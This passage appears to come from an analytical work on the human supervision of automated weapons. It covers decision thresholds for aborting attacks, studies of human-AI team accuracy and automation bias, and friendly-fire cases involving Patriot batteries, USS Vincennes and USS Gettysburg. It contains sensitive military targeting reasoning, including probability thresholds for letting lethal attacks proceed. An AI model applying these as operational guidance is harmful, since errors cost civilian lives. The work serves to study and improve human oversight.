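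Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that a person's value as a check on a system often depends on whether they formed their judgement independently of it or through it. A radiologist who reviews a scan that software has flagged also knows the patient's history. A surgeon who views the patient's organs through a digital overlay depends on it for what they see. An operator whose screen shows a red frame labelled "launcher" is closer to the surgeon.

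Designers could make the operator's check more independent by showing the plain picture before the label, which adds a few seconds. The operator could also use information the software does not have, such as another sensor, a report from a unit that can see the road, or the knowledge that farmers are moving irrigation pipes that week.

### How sure the operator needs to be

Even a good estimate of the chance does not tell the operator whether to stop the attack, because the two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Let p be the probability that the target is protected, for example because it is a civilian lorry. Let M be the cost of stopping a valid attack and H the harm of letting a wrong one go ahead. Letting the attack continue has an expected cost of p × H, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M. The operator should stop the attack if the first is greater, which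 means if

p > M / (M + H)

If H is nine times M, the operator should stop the attack whenever the chance that the target is protected is above 10%. On the road with few launchers, a flagged vehicle has a 51% chance of being civilian, so the operator should stop the attack. If an operator who is right 80% of the time also identifies the vehicle as a launcher, the chance falls to about 20%, which is still above the threshold. The force therefore needs better evidence than two readings of the same picture, such as seeing the crew raise the launch tubes.

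Where half the vehicles are launchers, a flagged vehicle has only a 2% chance of being civilian, and the attack can continue. If the operator thinks it is civilian, the chance rises to about 8%, which is still below the threshold. Letting the munition hit a vehicle that a trained operator believes to be civilian would often be wrong. The rule allows it here because M is set on the assumption that a launcher spared now will escape. If the munition can circle for another minute, M is only the harm caused by the delay. If H is then 99 times M, the threshold falls to 1%, and the operator should suspend the attack and look again.

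For a ship's crew facing a possible missile, M may be larger than H. If the missile could kill 200 sailors and a friendly jet on the same radar track would have a crew of two, the threshold could be far above 50%. If the object might instead be an airliner with 200 passengers, H is about as large as M, and the threshold falls to around 50%.

No operator can do this calculation during a dive, so the commander should turn the result into an abort criterion. For example, the criterion could require the operator to stop every attack on this road unless the tubes are visible.

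### Where the threshold rule fails

The rule lets a large enough advantage outweigh the harm of any wrong attack, which the law does not allow. If M were a thousand times H, the rule would permit an attack on a target that was 99% certain to be a hospital. An operator who knows that a target is protected must stop the attack whatever the advantage, and one who is in doubt must also apply the legal presumptions that favour civilians. The rule can help only with doubt that the law leaves to the attacker's judgement.

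It also deals only with identification. If a vehicle is certainly a launcher but is parked beside a full school, p is zero, but the attack may still cause excessive civilian harm.

People also disagree about how to measure M and H, and about whether the required certainty should depend on them at all. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) criticises the habit of treating certainty as one fixed threshold, and Sari cites it to support his view that the required certainty depends on the stakes. In moral philosophy, *In Dubious Battle* also rejects a threshold approach and treats killing under uncertainty as part of a general theory of decisions.

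In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), Haque calls this the Balancing Approach and opposes it, though he says leading states and scholars share it. In Haque and Al-Hakim's seminar on the article (2012), Haque objected that balancing ignores the moral difference between killing people and letting them die. He wants soldiers to reach a minimum level of certainty before using deadly force, however much is at stake. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque's later work, would set the minimum at a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the target is more likely than not a combatant. It also argues that the difference between killing and letting die should not count again above that level.

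H may not be a fixed number. Lazar (2015) argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the attacker acted, that the person was innocent. On that view, an attack with a 40% risk of error is more than four times as bad as one with a 10% risk.

Haque is right that a large enough M should not excuse an attack on somebody the operator has hardly identified. A commander should therefore also set a minimum level of certainty, so that the threshold rule can require more certainty than the minimum but never less. The threshold rule is also useful to people who dispute the numbers, because the commander has to state how many valid attacks the force is prepared to give up to prevent one wrong one.

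### When overriding makes results worse

An operator who stops attacks will sometimes stop valid ones. Suppose a weapon would carry out 100 engagements, 10 of them against the wrong target, and the operator stops 60% of the wrong ones and 15% of the valid ones. On average, the operator prevents 6 errors but loses 13.5 valid engagements. Without the operator, the outcome is correct in 90 of the 100 cases. With the operator, it is correct in only 82.5, consisting of 76.5 valid attacks that continue and 6 wrong ones that the operator stops.

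The operator's overrides prevent 6 wrong attacks but lose 13.5 valid ones. If both mistakes did equal harm, it would be better to have no operator. The overrides are worthwhile if the harm of a wrong attack (H) is more than 2.25 times the harm of losing a valid one (M). At nine to one, they prevent four times as much harm as they cause. For a gun that protects a ship, however, 13.5 lost engagements could mean 13 missiles getting through, which no captain could accept.

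The balance also depends on whether the munition can still attack after a stop. If each stop uses up the munition, the force loses all 13.5 valid attacks. If the munition can circle and later attack half of the wrongly spared launchers, the force loses fewer than 7.

As the software improves, the same operator's overrides become harder to justify. If only 1 engagement in 100 is wrong, the operator prevents 0.6 errors per 100 engagements but blocks almost 15 valid ones. The harm of a wrong engagement (H) would then have to be about 25 times the harm of losing a valid one (M) for the overrides to be worthwhile. A force that improves its software should therefore test its operators again and may need to change what it asks of them.

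An operator could stop an attack only on clear signs, such as a red cross or children beside the vehicle. Suppose this operator catches 40% of the 10 wrong engagements and stops only 2% of the right ones. This prevents 4 errors and loses fewer than 2 valid engagements, a much better ratio than the more cautious operator achieves, but 6 wrong attacks go ahead instead of 4. The more cautious operator still does slightly more good overall if a wrong attack is judged nine times as bad as a lost valid engagement, but the operator who waits for clear signs does better if it is judged three times as bad.

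These averages can help a force decide how to train operators and how much discretion to give them. But an operator who recognises a family in a lorry cannot excuse letting the attack continue by saying that operators are often wrong.

### What experiments show about joint decisions

Research suggests that people and AI systems together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two, by about a third of a standard deviation.

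The evidence applies only loosely to weapons because the study covers generative AI, such as chatbots, not software that classifies objects. The results also varied greatly between experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each step.

The same researchers' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments found the same pattern, and it is closer to the operator's situation because it mostly covered older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination beat both by about half a standard deviation, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by about the same amount. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains, and that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

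An operator who only repeats the software's task, and is worse at it, will therefore probably make the identification less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that other features of those experiments may explain this. On the road, the software could look for launchers while the operator looks for people nearby. An operator who sees a child on a bicycle can stop the attack even if the software is better at recognising launchers.

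Most of these experiments measured average performance, whereas a force will give up some attacks to prevent deaths. Using an operator with the software may therefore be the right choice even if the two together are less accurate than the software alone, as the count of 100 engagements shows. But a force cannot claim that adding an operator makes identification more accurate unless it has tested the operator and the software together.

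*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) explains mathematically why joint decisions often disappoint. If a person and a machine make too many of the same mistakes, no method that combines their answers according to how confident each is can outperform the better of the two. The paper's predictions closely matched results from experiments in which people and AI models sorted images. The analysis does not cover cases where the two exchange information and arrive at a new answer, as when an operator points the camera somewhere else.

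### Confidence scores and unfamiliar objects

Many systems display a confidence score with each identification. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that vehicles marked as launchers with 90% confidence are launchers nine times out of ten. A useful score is also higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. A system that is right 66% of the time and marks every vehicle "66%" is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help the operator decide which vehicles to check.

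*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants whose adviser separated them better were more likely to be more accurate than both the AI and their own unaided judgement. A force choosing between two equally accurate systems should therefore prefer the one with more informative confidence scores.

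A score can also be wrong because the base rate has changed. If engineers calibrated the software on a test range where half the vehicles were launchers, the correct score for a flagged vehicle there was 98%. On a road where one vehicle in 50 is a launcher, the same flag should score 49%. The operator needs to know which base rate the score assumes, or the software needs to update it for each mission. If the score already accounts for the road's base rate, the operator should not reduce it again for the same reason.

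Training data can distort both the software's output and the operator's judgement. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people online to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from one of two AI models. One model, trained on data with too many dengue cases, made it harder for participants to judge when to follow its advice, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The study was small and did not involve weapons, but software trained on thousands of pictures of launchers and few of farm lorries could cause the same problem.

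Confidence scores are least reliable for objects unlike those in the training data, because software can still give them high scores. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at UNIDIR quoted by Brookings, warns that the real battlefield will always vary more than the data developers use to build and test a system. For example, software that identifies launchers may give a low score to one with a new type of cover and a high score to a lorry with a crane folded over its cab.

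*Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study in which people working with an AI system did no better than the system alone on three difficult tasks with unfamiliar examples. An operator should therefore treat an unfamiliar object as a reason to doubt both their own judgement and the machine's. If the munition can wait, the operator should suspend the attack and get information from another source.

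### Forcing an attack

The operator may also believe that a vehicle is a launcher when the software has passed it over. Overriding the software to force an attack needs much stronger evidence than overriding it to stop one. For every 1,000 vehicles on the road where 1 in 50 is a launcher, the software misses 1 launcher and correctly passes over about 960 civilian vehicles. If an operator who is right 80% of the time thinks that one of the vehicles the software passed over is a launcher, the chance that it is one, by Bayes' rule, is still only about 1 in 240. Even where half the vehicles on the road are launchers, the chance is only 17%.

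If H is nine times M, an attack would be justified only if the chance that the vehicle is a launcher were at least 90%. To reach that level on the first road, the operator would need evidence about 8,600 times more likely to come from a launcher than from a civilian vehicle. The operator's own impression is only four times more likely to come from a launcher. Seeing the vehicle fire a rocket would be enough, but seeing a long shape under a tarpaulin would not.

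Before overriding a weapon to make it attack a vehicle, an operator should find out why it held back. If it had reached its limit on engagements, its failure to attack is not evidence of what the vehicle is, though only the commander should lift the limit. If the software matched the vehicle to a list of protected objects or received a signal from a friendly transponder, the operator has to explain why the match or signal is misleading before attacking.

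The operator also has to verify that this particular vehicle is a launcher. According to Sari's survey of military manuals, Denmark requires several types of information, preferably independent, and France requires positive identification when analysts study the target and again before any engagement. Both are sensible standards for a forcing override. Two people watching the same video would not meet the Danish standard, but a clear picture and a report from a patrol on the road might.

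A ship's crew in danger may have to act with less certainty, but the danger does not make an approaching object any more likely to be a missile. Suppose the software classifies the object as a civilian aircraft, but a helicopter crew has just watched it leave an enemy missile launcher. The captain could reasonably order the gun to fire, because the helicopter crew's report is independent of the ship's radar and waiting for a third source could mean losing the ship. If the only evidence is that the object is flying towards the ship, the captain should not, because airliners do that too.

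## How supervising operators have gone wrong

An operator has to look at the evidence and be willing to doubt it, but trained crews have sometimes failed to do either. Military investigators have reconstructed several cases in which a crew shot down a friendly or civilian aircraft that it might have recognised. Lack of time does not fully explain these mistakes. The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 had about a minute to decide, compared with 20 seconds for the operator in the ship's gun example.

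In most of these cases a person gave the order to fire, so the weapon was not acting autonomously. But the crews had to check an identification before the weapon took effect, which is much the same task a supervising operator has. A supervising operator is in a worse position, because the attack goes ahead if they do nothing.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, reports that the crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at the battery. The crew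 queried the object by radio through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and fired when it received no answer.

The crew had two signs that the Tornado was a missile, the symbol and the missing IFF reply, but both were weak. The Patriot's software classified objects partly by how they flew, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The software also counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile, so the crew's query was not an independent check on the symbol.

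The Patriot crew lacked the means to make better checks. It did not have the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of air traffic. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused the training on false alarms.

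According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes. The British finding is more useful to a commander, because a crew told to accept the system's label unless an aircraft replies can follow that procedure perfectly and still add almost no protection.

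### A second look that failed

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how it happened.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of the shootdown. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also recorded the jet as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken a jet for a missile, which flies much faster.

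John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led the work on operator vigilance after the two shootings, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that after the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the software in automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it, but put the launchers on standby so they could not fire. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge, ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker, found none, and hit the F/A-18 instead.

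In both versions, several people mistakenly believed there was a missile. Hawley explains the error better, though he was writing 14 years later and had long opposed the Army's use of automatic mode. If Central Command's version is right, the mistake was to treat agreement among three operators as confirmation, because operators who look at similar radar data through similar software do not make independent mistakes.

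If Hawley is right, the safeguard caused the accident, because in automatic mode the command to get ready was also the command to fire. A force that holds its weapons on standby needs separate commands for preparing a launcher and releasing it, and a display that shows the person giving the order which mode each battery is in. The crew could also have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to do so, but Hawley considers that judgment hindsight.

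### Why the Army trusted the Patriot

According to Hawley, the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few other objects could cause confusion. The Patriot works lower down, among aircraft. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War crews did use it, against Iraqi Scud missiles that flew too fast for step-by-step human control. There were reportedly close calls with friendly aircraft, but none ended in a shooting, and the Army was confident afterward. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the human side of automation, but he says he could not persuade the system's developers or trainers to be more cautious.

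The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion in 2005. It thought a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, would suit a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, friendly flights vastly outnumbered missiles, and with 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

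The Air Force had already applied a cruder remedy. After the second shooting, it barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get that approval. The Patriots fired no more missiles in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles arrived either, so the rule's effect on missile defence remained unknown.

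### Correct data, misread

Unlike the Patriot crews, who needed to doubt their system, the crew of USS Vincennes would have done better to consult theirs. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and military aircraft used. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays the results. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide how to respond to a possible threat. When the aircraft kept approaching and did not answer warnings, he ordered two missiles launched, which killed all 290 people on board.

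The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the Aegis system had collected accurate data. The crew's understanding of the situation differed from that data in several ways, some of which the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* also describes.

| | What the crew believed | What was true |
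|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Descending, perhaps to attack | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the captain fired |
| Speed | That of a fighter jet | Much slower |
| IFF signal | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used | The airliner was not sending that code |
| Route | Suspiciously far from the centre of the air corridor | 3 or 4 miles off centre in a corridor 20 miles wide |

The military code may have come from another aircraft. A sailor had pointed the IFF equipment at the airfield and had to move its search area by hand to follow the airliner. If he didn't, the equipment could have picked up a fighter on the ground or nearby. The crew relabelled the airliner an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the label.

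The altitude reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, when a sailor began reporting that it was descending. Three others agreed with him, though the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first of these reports, the captain decided to fire. The ship's large display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the captain and his assistants had to look back and forth between screens to combine the information.

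The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, doubted that the wrong altitude had been decisive. He reasoned that an unidentified aircraft had still left a military airfield, flown towards the ship during a gunfight and ignored warnings. This plausibly explains the captain's thinking, but it is weaker as evidence that the aircraft was hostile. An airliner on that route would also take off from the same airfield, Bandar Abbas, and fly towards the ship, and it might miss the warnings if its pilots were not listening on that frequency. A steady climb was one of the few facts that suggested an airliner, though the chairman noted that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

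Advice to trust the machine less would therefore have helped the Patriot crews but misled the crew of the Vincennes. A more useful approach is to separate what a sensor measures from what the software or a colleague concludes. Altitude is a measurement that anyone with the right screen can read again, whereas "anti-radiation missile" and "F-14" are conclusions, and an operator should ask what evidence supports them. Measurements can also be wrong or belong to another object, as the IFF code probably did, but they are usually quicker to check.

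### A friendly jet over the Red Sea

The investigation of USS Gettysburg, the cruiser that shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, found some of the same problems decades later. The crew was expecting Houthi drones and cruise missiles and mistook the returning jet for a cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The two airmen saw the ship's missile turn towards them and ejected. A minute later another F/A-18 came in to land, and a second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

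The ship's IFF would have identified both jets, but it was not working and the sailors on watch did not know that. Faulty equipment had prevented identification in the Tornado case too, but this time the fault was on the crew's own ship, where a display could have warned them. The ship's data link had also been failing for weeks, and the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements so that a helicopter could land. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the control room changed shifts while the jets were on their way back.

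The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was protecting and had taken no part in planning that day's mission.

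The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software and started 15 training initiatives. It also found the IFF fault on other ships. Correcting the fault removes one cause of misidentification, but it does not test whether a crew would now notice a different failure or heed a call to halt.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment on it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this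 overreliance levelled off among those who knew most.

This suggests that a short introduction to AI might make new operators trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors. The study cannot prove this, because it compared people with different existing backgrounds and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public, who were not under missile attack and had no commander waiting for an answer.

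Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel for *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, their performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly. Performance also tended to drop sharply once people were busy more than about 70% of the time.

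Sixteen is not a safe number for other weapons, because those missiles flew largely by themselves and choosing which one to redirect is a different task from finding a child beside a truck. As the time test showed, an operator may be able to supervise only one of five munitions diving together. The 70% figure is more useful to a commander, who can measure how busy operators are in a drill and reduce the number of weapons before the operators reach that level.

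### Approving without checking

An operator who approves whatever the software proposes is rubber-stamping. A force can often recognise this from records showing that decisions take the same few seconds whether the picture is clear or confusing, that operators check no other sensor, and that they hardly ever disagree with the software. Rare disagreement alone does not prove rubber-stamping, because the software may be right nearly every time. A better test is to insert known errors into drills and count how many the operators catch.

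The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping involves software that recommends targets but leaves a person to order the strike. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to check independently that each target was lawful.

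Anonymous interviews and descriptions of the rules cannot establish how most reviewers behaved. Logs of how long each review took and what the reviewer opened would be much better evidence. By March 2026, AI-assisted weapons in Iran and the Gulf had raised similar concerns. The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions does not settle them, because that person could still spend only seconds on a target.

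The remedy with the most direct evidence is training in which the system deliberately makes errors. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although some people still followed wrong advice. The sample was small and the setting was not military, but the result fits the Army's experience. Hawley reports that after 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootings to Patriot training and taught crews to query the system about its classifications. He thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. Similar errors still occurred in later tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

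Crews seem to learn to recognise the particular errors they have practised, so trainers should vary them. For example, one drill could label a civilian aircraft as a missile, and the next could switch off the IFF without warning. Drills should also include correct identifications that look odd. Otherwise, operators may learn to treat every unusual picture as a mistake and stop valid attacks.

The evidence for adding a second reviewer, a popular remedy, is discouraging. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation experiment. The pairs were just as likely to follow wrong instructions from the automation and to miss problems it did not report. Warning people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unreported problems.

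The second person therefore needs independent information and should record a judgement before hearing the first person's. After the Vincennes shooting, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended that a designated officer confirm important reports, especially those that change the assessment of the situation just as the captain is about to fire. Giving a second person one fact to check is more promising than asking them to provide general oversight. On the Vincennes, the check would have meant reading the altitude off the screen.

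### Missing what the machine does not report

In 2004 an American general asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and Puscas both consider it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant for long periods.

Two signs of failing vigilance are that operators react more slowly as a watch goes on and that they look up only when the system sounds an alert. The second habit leaves them dependent on the system even for problems it cannot detect. A trainer can reveal this habit in a drill by inserting a problem without an alert, such as a friendly aircraft that the software has failed to mark.

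Commanders can limit the length of a watch and the number of weapons each operator supervises. But a very low workload is also dangerous, because an operator with nothing to do is less likely to notice the first sign of trouble. The limits should therefore leave the operator some real work, such as the search for civilians suggested earlier.

Shift changes need particular care because the incoming operator may be rested but does not yet know which aircraft are due back or what equipment has failed. If friendly jets are approaching, the commander can delay the change by ten minutes or keep both operators at the console until the jets land.

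### Distrust after false alarms

An operator can also trust the machine too little. If it raises false missile alarms every night, the crew may start to silence its alerts, wait too long for confirmation, or stop attacks that should continue. Hawley warns that when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on examining each one may give the system too little freedom to defend them.

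A crew's distrust of its equipment shows up as a growing delay in responding to alerts, or a rise in overrides that later turn out to be wrong. A force should look at both before it blames the crew. A crew that ignores a sensor which is wrong half the time may be behaving sensibly, and the remedy is then to repair the sensor. The Gettysburg's sailors said that their IFF had frequent problems of several kinds. Intermittent faults are especially hard to handle, because an operator who has learned to ignore the equipment will also ignore it when it works.

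Displays that show uncertainty can help an operator decide case by case whether to trust the machine. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* with 30 flight instructors in a simulator, using software that advised them on ice forming on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the software was overall, while the other half saw its confidence updated during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and were more willing to change their response when the first one did not work.

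The pilots had a few simple options and could see quickly whether a response was working. The crew of an air-defence gun usually gets no such feedback until the object has crashed. A confidence display would also have done little to protect the Tornado if the software had reported high confidence, since the aircraft met all the software's criteria. The crew needed to know how broad those criteria were, and a label such as "fits a missile or a descending aircraft" would have given them more information than a percentage.

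Hawley adds that designers usually have to find good displays by trial and error with experienced operators. American procurement tends to leave such testing until the design is almost complete, when changing it costs too much. A force that wants a display its crews can use has to have those crews test an early version.

### Lost skill

Operators who rarely practise a task lose the ability to do it. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that the officers who controlled Patriot engagements had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had weakened. Automation was only part of the cause. According to Hawley, the Army had also cut training and filled its crews with less experienced soldiers after 1991, apparently on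 the common assumption that a more automated system needs less expertise.

He argues that operators usually need to understand how the software reaches its conclusions and where it tends to fail in order to step in at the right moment. He says an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

A crew with this problem may still pass its tests. Hawley says the Army judged crews by how well they performed set drills, and its own investigators criticised the emphasis on rote learning. A trainer can expose the problem by changing the scenario halfway through and seeing whether the crew carries on with the original drill. Another quick test is to ask an operator why the software has labelled an object as it has.

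Hawley recommends training crews on hard and varied cases, giving them more training time, and keeping them in their postings long enough to become proficient. By 2017 the Army had made only some of these changes. Most of the new training was added to old courses, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one, so Hawley's full recommendations remain largely untested on Patriot crews. He points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as places where people do complex and dangerous work reliably, though he admits that some of them had to build cultures at odds with the organisations around them. Simulators help, but designers struggle to reproduce the extreme situations in which an operator's skill matters most.

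### Pressure from command

Operators also respond to what their superiors seem to want. After an Iraqi attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, American captains in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at and had an unambiguous duty to protect their crews. The revision was a reasonable response to the attack, but it made holding fire seem riskier. Before the Vincennes shooting, intelligence officers had also warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday, which primed the crew to see one.

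The Patriot crews worked under a similar influence. Hawley thinks they believed the system because their training and their commanders' attitude had taught them to. An order to "supervise" has little effect if operators are otherwise always told to fire fast. Hawley says that for about 20 years American air-defence systems were required to have "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined, and that developers and commanders often treated the requirement as met if somebody was sitting at the console.

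A commander can look for signs of this pressure in how people behave. One sign is that operators stop fewer attacks after a superior criticises one of them for stopping a valid attack. Another is that operators voice doubts privately after a mission but never on the radio during it. A third is that officers in briefings report how many targets they struck but not how many they checked and rejected. Any of these can have an innocent cause, such as better intelligence, so the commander should compare them with results from drills in which the correct decision is known.

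The written abort criteria described earlier are one remedy, because they let an operator stop an attack without appearing to defy anyone. Another is to rehearse disagreement. On the Vincennes one officer raised the possibility of an airliner, and on the Gettysburg people called for a cease-fire, but neither crew had a reliable way to turn that doubt into a pause. In a drill, the trainer can have the most junior sailor call "hold fire" at a bad moment and see whether the captain stops to check the altitude, the IFF and the list of returning aircraft. The captain may be right to refuse if a missile is five seconds away, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, which is enough time to look again.

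## Moral reasons to stop an attack that the law allows

An operator may identify a target correctly, know that the attack is lawful, and still want to stop it. The law of war does not oblige soldiers to attack everyone they may lawfully attack. But the operator may have orders to attack, and stopping the attack may endanger other people, so the operator needs to know which moral reasons are good enough to justify stopping it.

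An operator might have to decide whether to stop an attack on an armed enemy soldier who appears to be giving up. A loitering munition that searches for people with rifles selects him as he climbs out of a trench, and the operator sees him for ten seconds before the last abort point. The soldier's rifle hangs from its strap, he holds one hand at shoulder height, and he keeps looking back. If he were clearly surrendering, the law would require the operator to stop the munition. But he still has the rifle, and he could be waving to somebody behind him. Nobody doubts that he is a soldier, so the presumption that protects possible civilians doesn't apply. This example assumes that a reasonable attacker could lawfully let the attack continue.

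### Mercy toward a lawful target

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer discusses soldiers who chose not to shoot an enemy they could lawfully have killed. One was George Orwell, who during the Spanish Civil War saw a half-dressed enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, holding up his trousers. Orwell held fire partly because he was a poor shot and partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot fascists, but he saw this man as a fellow creature. Walzer thought that such refusals, now known as "naked soldier" cases, show what it means to say that an enemy has a right to life.

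In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) use these stories to argue against unsupervised autonomous weapons. They accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow the law better than people do, but they worry that a machine will attack every target it is allowed to attack. Human soldiers use less force than the law permits, because they sometimes hold back out of pity, on principle or on a whim. Someone facing a human soldier can therefore hope to be spared, and the soldier remains free to refuse to attack. Shany and Shereshevsky regard this freedom as part of human dignity and of the humanitarian spirit behind the law.

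Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh the loss of the freedom to spare lawful targets. Designers might build machines that sometimes spare these targets, which would weaken the argument based on that loss. Shany and Shereshevsky see few signs that states plan to build such machines, and they point out that a machine built to imitate people might also imitate revenge.

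A supervised weapon leaves a person free to refuse, which meets Shany and Shereshevsky's definition of meaningful human control. But it makes mercy harder. Orwell spared the man by doing nothing, whereas the operator has to notice the soldier's hand, make a decision and press a button within ten seconds, and someone who would never have pulled a trigger may still fail to do that. Shany and Shereshevsky also say that the formal ability to choose is what matters, even under heavy pressure. That standard is too generous to a force whose operator has time to check only one of five munitions, because the soldiers under the other four can't reasonably hope that anyone will spare them.

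Lawyers have also disagreed about whether attackers have a legal duty to spare such a man. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance that would require attackers to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, which could mean capturing a soldier instead of killing him. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, key states and commentators largely rejected this requirement. So if a patrol could easily capture the soldier at the trench, the operator has a strong moral reason to stop the munition, but probably no legal duty to do so.

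### Dignity and who makes the decision

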